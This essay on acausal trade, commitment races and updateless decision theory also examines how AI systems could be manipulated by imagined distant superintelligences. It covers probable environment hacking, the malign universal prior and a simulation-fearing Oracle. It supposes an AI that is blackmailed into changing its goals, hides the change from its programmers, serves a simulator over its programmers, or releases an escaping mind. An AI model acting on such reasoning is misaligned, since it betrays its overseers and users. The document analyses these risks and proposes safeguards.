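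Two agents can reach the worst outcome without being greedy. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish bullies, but define bullying slightly differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have got. When they meet years later, they fight an all-out war.

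The difference can be small. Suppose you and the other islander have 10 units of benefit to share, but they can use at most 6. The Nash solution is 5 each, which maximises the product of your shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is 6.25 for you and 3.75 for them, which is 62.5% of the most each of you could have had. If you favour the second and they favour the first, each of you sees the other's request as bullying, and you go to war over a difference of 1.25 units.

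Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to be dangerous may still commit before they are clever enough to see this coming. They would all gain by learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner than the rest. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are fairly rare among people by saying that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI could do it by changing its code. He isn't certain that the problem is big.

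*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now thinks the proposal might only stop a small overlap between two sets of demands from escalating. Someone else has suggested a compulsory cooling-off period, after which each side confirms or withdraws its commitment based on what the others have done. That could help agents in contact, but the islanders can't see each other's provisional commitments.

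### What updatelessness promises

An updateless agent seems to have no need to race to commit first, because learning about your commitment won't make it give way unless giving way was already part of its policy. Some people conclude that superintelligences will be updateless and will bargain without trouble, but Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that this is unlikely.

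His argument starts from a version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of the coin, with $100 to pay and $1,000 to win. Before you know the digit, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. If you work out the digit and act on it, you lose that $450. But knowing more mathematics helps you with many other things. You face the same trade-off with information about a rival in Chicken. If you respond to what your rival does, you can always avoid a crash, but a rival who knows this will never swerve.

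Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant. It can learn the digit and pay anyway, because its earlier self would have wanted it to. Soto agrees, and says the problem is deciding in advance which facts your choices should depend on. No rule settles this for every agent, because the answer depends on what the agent believed at the start. If two updateless islanders each start out nearly sure that the other will learn first, both will insist, like the two overconfident players of Chicken. Yudkowsky is right about what a single agent can safely learn, but two agents can still start with incompatible beliefs.

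A commenter on Soto's post would be updateless about observations but not about calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so a race to commit should end somewhere reasonable. It would refuse to pay in the pi game, and the commenter accepts that loss because such games are probably rare. Soto replies that bargaining can produce equivalent situations, and that agents who don't make the same distinction might exploit one who does.

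### Possibilities you had not thought of

The earlier you commit, the more likely you are to have overlooked a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility that its initial beliefs didn't include.

In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and moves first. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves and the predictor doesn't, and nothing if the predictor swerves and she doesn't. She decides never to swerve, because the predictor will foresee this and swerve. But the predictor drives straight at her. It occurs to her only now that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve, whatever they foresee.

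If Alice is closed-minded, she keeps to her policy and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks which policy she would have chosen at the start if she had thought of crazy predictors. Let *p* be the probability she should have assigned to them then. Never swerving loses her 10*p* on average, and being willing to swerve loses her 1, so she should swerve if *p* is above 1/10. If *p* is 0.2, for example, a closed-minded Alice loses 2 on average and an open-minded Alice loses 1.

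But a sane predictor can take advantage of this. It foresees that driving straight at Alice will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve, so it drives straight at her. She loses 1, though the predictor would have given way if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid this trick and also follow the policy that looks best once it has thought of the new possibility. They would put up with the trick, which seems right when a crash is so much worse than giving way. Alice still doesn't have to give in every time she thinks of something new, because by the same calculation she shouldn't swerve if *p* is 0.05.

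Alice could have allowed from the start for "something I haven't thought of". According to a reply in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, this might prevent some bad commitments, but Alice would still have to decide what to do once she had thought of crazy predictors in particular. She also needs a way to work out what she should have believed at the start, and Macé and colleagues leave that question open.

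If you want to commit early, vowing to ignore the other islander is the least dangerous option, because you demand nothing that could clash with their demands. If you both make this vow, you miss an even bargain worth 3, but neither of you gets −9. You could make the vow open-minded by letting yourself reconsider if you think of something that would have changed your mind at the outset. A more frightening version of a threat you had already decided to refuse wouldn't count.

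### Reasons to wait

When Kokotajlo first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he had no way to bind himself.

Suppose you are 80% sure that fruit tree lovers are common enough to make pruning worth 1 a week, net of your effort. There is a 20% chance that beetle lovers outnumber them, in which case pruning loses you 3 a week. A binding vow to prune for ten years is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 a week, or 104 in total. If a year of thinking would settle the question, you could wait and then prune only if it was worthwhile, which is worth 0.8 a week for the other nine years, or about 374. Binding yourself now is therefore a mistake, though pruning without a vow during the first year would be slightly better than waiting.

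Waiting needn't lose you the bargain either, because an isolated counterparty can't see when you decide. It responds to its guess about what you will eventually do, and it may be able to guess that someone like you would start pruning after a year's thought.

People today may also be the wrong ones to settle the terms. One commenter in the online debate agrees with Yudkowsky that acausal trade and extortion between humans and AIs probably don't work, but worries about what happens once advanced AI exists. The argument against them relies on how little a human can know about an AI, so it wouldn't apply between two superintelligences. The commenter doubts that people will soon solve the philosophical problems involved without a superintelligence's help. In the meantime, the commenter wants civilisation to get better at philosophy, and wants AI systems that can correct their users' philosophical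 mistakes instead of deferring to them. This seems a better use of the time than drafting terms now, though the effort will be wasted if those AI systems commit themselves before they have thought the matter through.

More intelligence may not be enough to solve the problem, though. Soto points out that turning the solar system into a computer doesn't get harder as you become cleverer, but beating a copy of yourself at Go does, because the copy becomes cleverer too. Bargaining may be more like Go, since agents that get better at coordinating also get better at tricking each other out of a larger share. This is a good reason not to assume that our successors will find bargaining easy, but they will still know more than we do, so it doesn't justify committing now.

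Critch thinks other civilisations would let us take our time. In *Acausal normalcy*, he expects civilisations to commonly disagree internally about what the shared norms are, and thinks the norms probably include tolerance for civilisations that are still working out what to endorse. He encourages readers to consider whether they want such norms to affect their judgement at all, so that they have a chance to reject them. Tolerance is plausible for norms that many civilisations share, because each of them had to discover the norms at some point. A single counterparty with its own demands might be less patient.

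### Deals that knowledge destroys

Some deals are possible only while neither side knows how things will turn out. You can't buy fire insurance for a house that has already burned down. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this case for agreements about the wealth advanced AI might create. For example, two great powers could agree to share future resources while neither knows which will come out ahead.

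In its simplest example, one of two agents will get 100 units of resources and the other will get 25, with equal chances of either outcome. Each agent values resources at the square root of the amount, so 100 units are worth 10 and 25 units are worth 5. Without a deal, each expects an average value of 7.5. If they agree in advance to split the total equally, each is certain to get 62.5 units, which are worth about 7.9. If they wait until they know who has the 100 units, that agent would have to give up 37.5 units for nothing, so it has no reason to agree.

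Partial knowledge also reduces the gain from a deal. At even odds, each agent would swap the gamble for a guaranteed 56.25 units, which leaves 12.5 of the 125 to bargain over. If a forecast then gives one of them a 90% chance of getting the 100, that agent wants at least 90.25 units and the other at least 30.25, which leaves only 4.5. Forethought proves, in a similar model of the two great powers, that the expected gain from a deal can only shrink with delay. News that makes the odds more even adds less to the gain than equally likely news that makes them less even takes away.

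It is already too late to benefit from some acausal deals. In a 2017 post on LessWrong, Armstrong imagines learning that there was an even chance you would have been born with completely different values. Before you existed, it might have been worth agreeing that, whichever values you ended up with, you would give some weight to the others. But you now know which values you have, so you gain nothing by keeping an agreement you never made. Armstrong says this kind of insurance always comes too late, unless you might be a simulation run before the real agent exists, a large network of agents enforces the agreement, or people with the other values exist somewhere and you care about what happens there.

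The insurance scheme for civilisations that lose control to AI has the same weakness, because a civilisation that waits to see whether it survives has no selfish reason to join afterwards.

The bargain over trees and tortoises doesn't depend on ignorance in this way. You and the other islander gain from it because you like different things, and that will still be true when you know more about the region. If you learn that nobody lives on the second island, you lose only a bargain that was never available. You might reduce *D* by finding out what the other islander has already decided, but you can study what islanders are like in general without finding that out. So you have little reason to hurry.

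If a deal depends on uncertainty, you can still limit what you stake on it. Forethought warns that people may sign away things whose value they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost at once for very little. Forethought's suggested safeguards include cancelling any deal that a later judge finds was unwise given what the parties could have known when they made it, and capping what each person can commit, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim on future resources.

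The islanders have no judge, but they don't need one to set a cap. If you vow to prune one week in ten and keep the other nine free, a mistake that would have lost you 3 a week loses you an average of 0.3 a week.

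## Choosing not to model the other side at all

Even a capped vow requires you to think about the other islander, and *k* in the inequality is the burden and risk of that thinking. Part of *k* is time. Pruning takes an afternoon a week and counts as a loss of 1, so spending a second afternoon a week wondering about the other islander is a loss of about 1 as well. In the running example, *q* × *D* × *b* is 2, which no longer exceeds *c* + *k*, so you might as well forget about the second island.

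The rest of *k* is the risk that thinking about the counterparty will harm you. The other islander can't send you anything, so they can influence your decisions only through your mental picture of them. Suppose they would dig up the tortoise nests unless you pruned. If you have never imagined a second island, this policy can't make you prune, and an islander who can predict you has no reason to adopt it. Not thinking about them won't protect the nests from an islander who would dig them up regardless.

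A counterparty can't influence an agent that is unable to model it, or one that never considers that their choices might be linked. Such an agent also misses every offer the counterparty might make. Whether ignoring the counterparty is worthwhile therefore depends on the agent. Most of the debate has been about AI systems, which might one day model a distant counterparty much better than you can.

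### Four dangers of a detailed model

Yudkowsky has suggested that the first very capable AI systems shouldn't think about distant superintelligences at all. Thinking about them poses four main dangers.

An AI that predicts a hostile superintelligence in enough detail may end up running one inside itself, and that mind might escape. The AI should therefore avoid modeling hostile superintelligences in that much detail.

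The AI could also form false beliefs about its surroundings. If it decides that a distant superintelligence is probably simulating it, it may conclude that everything it sees really has whatever causes that superintelligence wants.

The AI could also be blackmailed. It might predict how a superintelligence that wants only paperclips would act, and conclude that the superintelligence will do something terrible unless the AI changes its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.

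Finally, a detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain sentient beings, whom the AI could harm just by running the model. Writers on the subject call this "mindcrime".

A hostile mind can escape from a model, and sentient beings can suffer in one, only if the model is extremely detailed, so someone reasoning with pencil and paper doesn't need to worry about either. False beliefs and blackmail require only an argument that the AI finds convincing, so these risks could affect a much less powerful system.

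### Probable environment hacking

Probable environment hacking is a more precise version of the danger of false beliefs. Suppose programmers build an AI to do whatever the people typing its instructions really want. The AI receives only keystrokes, so it has to infer who is typing them. A distant superintelligence could run a huge number of copies of the AI and feed them all the same keystrokes. If the AI believes this is happening, it should conclude that the superintelligence is the most likely source of the keystrokes it receives. It may then try to please the superintelligence instead of its programmers.

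The argument depends on three conditions:

- The AI reasons about what causes its sense data, and regards itself as a part of the world that something else could copy.
- It expects distant superintelligences to treat their decisions as linked to its model of them, much as a functional reasoner would, and to care about what happens in its part of the universe.
- Its goals refer to its surroundings in such a way that new beliefs about them can change what it tries to do.

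The superintelligence would use a little computing power on the copies and might gain control of everything that the AI later controls. It would do even better if the AI expected the copies and the superintelligence never had to run them. In both cases, the harm comes from the AI's own model. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noticed this problem, and Rolf Nelson's proposal for deterring a rogue AI was a less general form of it.

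The argument is also weaker because the superintelligence might be bluffing. An AI that can't check whether the copies exist should realise that the superintelligence has little reason to run them, just as someone who makes a threat has little reason to carry it out if you can't check whether they did. But an AI might not reason that far, and its designers wouldn't want to rely on it doing so. They would be safer with an input they could operate directly, such as a switch, because it would work whatever the AI believed about its surroundings.

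One participant in the online discussion thinks the problem affects most realistic designs. An updateless AI that already knew its goal could act as if it were real, since a real AI has far more influence than its simulated copies. But an AI that learns its goal by watching people doesn't yet have a goal to apply this rule to. It might decide that the people it is watching are imitations, and learn whatever wishes the simulator gave them. Another participant replied that an AI in the real world could discount the idea that it is simulated, and would then learn from real people. This policy is sensible, but designers would have to specify exactly which hypotheses the AI should discount, and nobody has shown how to do that.

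### Whether simplicity favours simulators

Christiano made a related argument in a 2016 blog post about the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 as a formal way of weighting hypotheses by their simplicity. The prior gives a weight of 2⁻ᴸ to every computer program that is *L* bits long, takes no input and prints a string of symbols. The probability of a string is proportional to the total weight of all the programs that print it. After seeing 0101, for example, you predict the next digit by comparing the weight of the programs that print 01010 with the weight of those that print 01011. A program that is ten bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times as much weight, however long either takes to run.

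In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), Mark Xu imagines using this method to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person's room, another the Earth, and a third the whole universe from its beginning. The third might be the shortest because the universe may have had a simpler starting point than the Earth, though the program must also specify where in the universe to find the typing. A fourth program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types. If their universe is simple enough, this program might be the shortest of the four.

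The inhabitants could predict the typing correctly for a long time to keep their program in contention, then output a false prediction just before an important decision. Anyone relying on that prediction would then do what the inhabitants wanted.

Xu guesses that it takes between 10 and 1,000 bytes to specify a universe that produces agents with goals. By the time someone uses the prior for an important decision, any program that fits everything they have seen would be at least a million bytes long, so specifying such a universe adds very little to the length. The agents can also concentrate their efforts. They might focus on one in a thousand decisions, and on only one in a million to one in a billion universes, because the others use versions of the prior that give the agents little weight. This would multiply their influence on the decisions they choose by between a billion and a trillion.

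Suppose the shortest program with such agents is 20 bits longer than the shortest honest one, so it would normally get about a millionth as much weight. If the agents can multiply that weight by a billion, their program gets nearly a thousand times as much weight as the honest one, and they control the prediction. If they can multiply it by only a thousand, their program gets about a thousandth as much. Xu's figures are rough guesses, so they show that the agents could dominate the prior, but not that they do.

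Michael Cohen argues in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that such agents don't account for most of the prior, because nobody living inside a program can see what it prints. Cohen imagines that they understand everything about their program except its 80 printing instructions, each of which could print a 0, print a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possibilities, and they could not learn from anything in their world which is correct. They would also be risking their lives, since whoever is running the program would stop running it once it made a wrong prediction.

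Christiano replied that the agents don't have to identify the right instructions. They could write the same message in many places at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or building a vast number of cameras. Most ways of reading data from their universe would miss all the copies, but some would pick one up. An honest program has the same difficulty, because it has to pick out one particular camera on Earth from an entire universe, and Christiano thinks this is even less likely than picking up one of the agents' copies. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents are at a special disadvantage, but their strategy still requires a civilisation to put enormous effort into something without ever finding out whether it worked.

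*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, also questions whether the agents can understand the prior well enough to control it while using less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A commenter replied that such gaps in computing power are very common, because most problems can be solved by both slow and fast methods. This makes the gap plausible, but the agents would still have to find a fast method for this problem.

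In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth gives the argument more credit than before. Wyeth had dismissed it on the grounds that if ideal reasoning says you may be in a simulation, you should take that seriously and not call it an attack. Wyeth's view changed because the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that its user is part of the world. A person expects to find themselves on an inhabited planet. Under the prior, this is surprising, since the data could just as well have come from inside a star. A hypothesis about a civilisation that seeks out decision makers to influence explains it with little added complexity, so the prior gives that hypothesis more weight than a person would.

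But the hypothesis requires the other universe to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have plenty of computing power. Its inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, and people here must be able to reason about them. The hypothesis should also gradually become less probable if important decisions keep passing without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so a real AI would have the problem only if its approximation did.

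### An adviser that thinks it is in a simulation

Matolcsi doubts that the argument depends on the universal prior. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, a 2024 post, he imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only makes predictions. Humanity has to choose between fighting an alien civilisation and giving in to its territorial demands, so people ask the Oracle how likely humanity's president is to approve of each choice ten years later.

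The Oracle reasons that such moments are easy to simulate, so it is probably in a simulation. It guesses that the simulators are more likely to share the aliens' values than humanity's unusual ones, and so would show it a president who approves if it recommends giving in and disapproves if it recommends war. Expecting approval, it recommends giving in, and the humans follow its advice.

Suppose the Oracle is 99% sure that it is in a simulation of this kind. In the real world, the president would approve of war with a probability of 90% and of giving in with a probability of 20%. The Oracle's estimates are then

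- war: 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, or about 1%
- giving in: 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.992, or about 99%

Matolcsi thinks the humans' main mistake was to ask for a probability. A real choice matters much more than a simulated one because it affects large parts of the universe instead of one small simulation. If it matters a million times as much, an approved war is worth 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 9,000 in expectation, and approved concessions are worth about 2,001. War is better, even though the Oracle is still 99% sure it is in a simulation.

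An AI that weighs its choices this way could think about simulators without letting them control it. They could still influence it by offering a large enough reward outside the simulation, but Matolcsi considers that a fair deal rather than a trick. He follows the same rule in his own decisions.

A commenter objected that nobody knows what the simulators want, so their opposing wishes should cancel out. Matolcsi replied that they would all like people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators want and then does it. This is a good reply because simulators with different values could share that demand. But it doesn't give you a reason to comply if you have already discounted the worlds in which they could reward you.

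Even so, Matolcsi says probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term. There are more ordinary reasons why it is hard to build a truthful Oracle and dangerous to rely on one.

### Designing an AI to leave the subject alone

The simplest precaution is to keep a limited AI from thinking about distant superintelligences. Such an AI does particular jobs for people and doesn't act in the world on its own judgement. No known job of this kind requires such thinking, so the AI has little to gain from it, while *k* could be enormous. Designers might also add alarms that go off if the AI starts to imagine a superintelligence trying to influence it.

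In *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), Armstrong suggests removing the motive to trade instead. He imagines two AI systems that can't communicate. Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. Each can make either one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants. They reason identically, so both will help each other or neither will. If both help, each gets ten of the item it wants instead of one.

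Armstrong then supposes that Clippy comes on only if some event *X* happens, which is almost certain but could fail. Let *p* be the number of paperclips. He changes Clippy's goal to

*p*′ = *p* − E(*p* | not *X*)

where E(*p* | not *X*) is the number of paperclips you would expect if Clippy never came on. Stapley has no way to find out whether Clippy is on, so if it helps at all, it makes ten paperclips in either case. If both help, Clippy's score is therefore about 10 − 10 = 0. If neither helps, Clippy makes one paperclip that wouldn't have existed without it, and scores 1 − 0 = 1. With the same change to Stapley's goal, both do better by looking after themselves.

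The subtraction also removes the motive to give in to threats. Suppose a distant agent destroys 100 paperclips because it predicts that Clippy would refuse its demands. If the agent can't tell whether Clippy is on, it destroys them either way. The loss appears in both terms and cancels, so Clippy gains nothing by giving in.

One commenter worried that Clippy might replace other paperclip makers with its own machines and take credit for their output. The reply was that the design wouldn't have this problem, which seems right because the formula subtracts whatever the other makers would have produced without Clippy. A more serious objection is that some counterparties might be able to check whether Clippy exists and help only if it does, in which case the benefit would no longer cancel out.

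Simulators could do this easily, because they would control whether the simulated Clippy was turned on. Armstrong proposes making the AI value only what happens in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics and will last for trillions of years. Such an AI would dismiss the most convincing miracle as a fluke, so he also considers giving unrealistic worlds a low weight instead of none. The drawback of both versions is that an AI that is in fact in a simulation will neglect the world it is in.

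Excluding the topic altogether is also difficult because a capable reasoner is likely to meet it anyway. For example, to explain well why nobody has seen any aliens, an AI has to consider what advanced civilisations would do, and some of them might build superintelligences or run simulations. Designers would have to block a question that the AI has good reason to ask, without damaging its ability to answer related ones. This is easier if the AI's job has nothing to do with astronomy.

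*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a capable AI may eventually think about a topic its makers tried to keep it from considering, and that they should instead make it able to handle the topic safely. The post offers no method for this. If that argument is right, exclusion is at best a temporary measure for early systems. Armstrong's altered goals and Matolcsi's weighting don't depend on the AI's ignorance, so they might still work after it has thought of the topic.

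### Advice for people who are worried

People can't make themselves unable to think about a subject, and some who come across acausal threats find it hard to stop thinking about them. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, has written advice for them. About once a month, the moderators hear from a new user who is worried about Roko's basilisk or something similar. Other users used to explain why the threat doesn't work, and the newcomer would often reply with a special case the explanation hadn't covered.

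It seems to Raemon that no explanation really satisfies people in this state. They are in a loop of anxiety, and looking for a better argument keeps it going because they can always wonder whether they have understood the argument properly. Raemon therefore recommends finding something else interesting to think about, or going outside for fresh air, so that the loop can wind down.

There are also reasons to think these people aren't in danger. To make a specific deal with a future AI, you would have to simulate it in great detail, and vaguely imagining it isn't enough. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying this. A commenter adds that you can understand a decision theory very well without using it to make decisions.

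Raemon also argues that if acausal trade is risky, you shouldn't think about it, and if it isn't, worrying about it is mostly a waste of time. This leaves out the chance of finding a good offer, but that chance is small for someone working with pencil and paper, and anxiety makes *k* large. The argument is sound for Raemon's audience, though it doesn't apply to someone who studies the subject calmly.

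Raemon recommends sleep, exercise and time with friends, starting with a ten-minute walk if exercise is a struggle. Talking to someone in person will probably help more than writing to them online. A therapist may help too, and anyone who can't stop thinking about the subject could ask a psychiatrist about depression or anxiety. Raemon guesses that one of these conditions is relevant in more than 30% of cases where the worry has lasted over a month.

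Raemon suggests that people who can't stop thinking about the subject consider Critch's picture of a whole society of distant civilisations with shared norms, instead of one frightening counterparty. Critch has heard from a few people that thinking about acausal trade harmed the mental health of someone they knew, and he blames a habit of concentrating on the worst possible trades. But one anxious reader found Critch's view a bit more frightening, because it means that distant agents can deal with each other by reasoning alone, without simulations. That fear is understandable but mistaken, because a short argument doesn't help you tell a real threat from a bluff, and so gives a threatener no more reason to carry out a threat.

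Another commenter objected that telling people to move on means not taking the question seriously, but agreed that this is often the right thing to do, since nobody yet knows how to approach many important questions. Raemon knows roughly a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously but aren't worried about extortion, and who mostly get on with their jobs, friends and hobbies. But Raemon has never watched anyone go from being very worried to not being worried, calls the suggestions first guesses, and has asked people who have recovered to describe what helped them.
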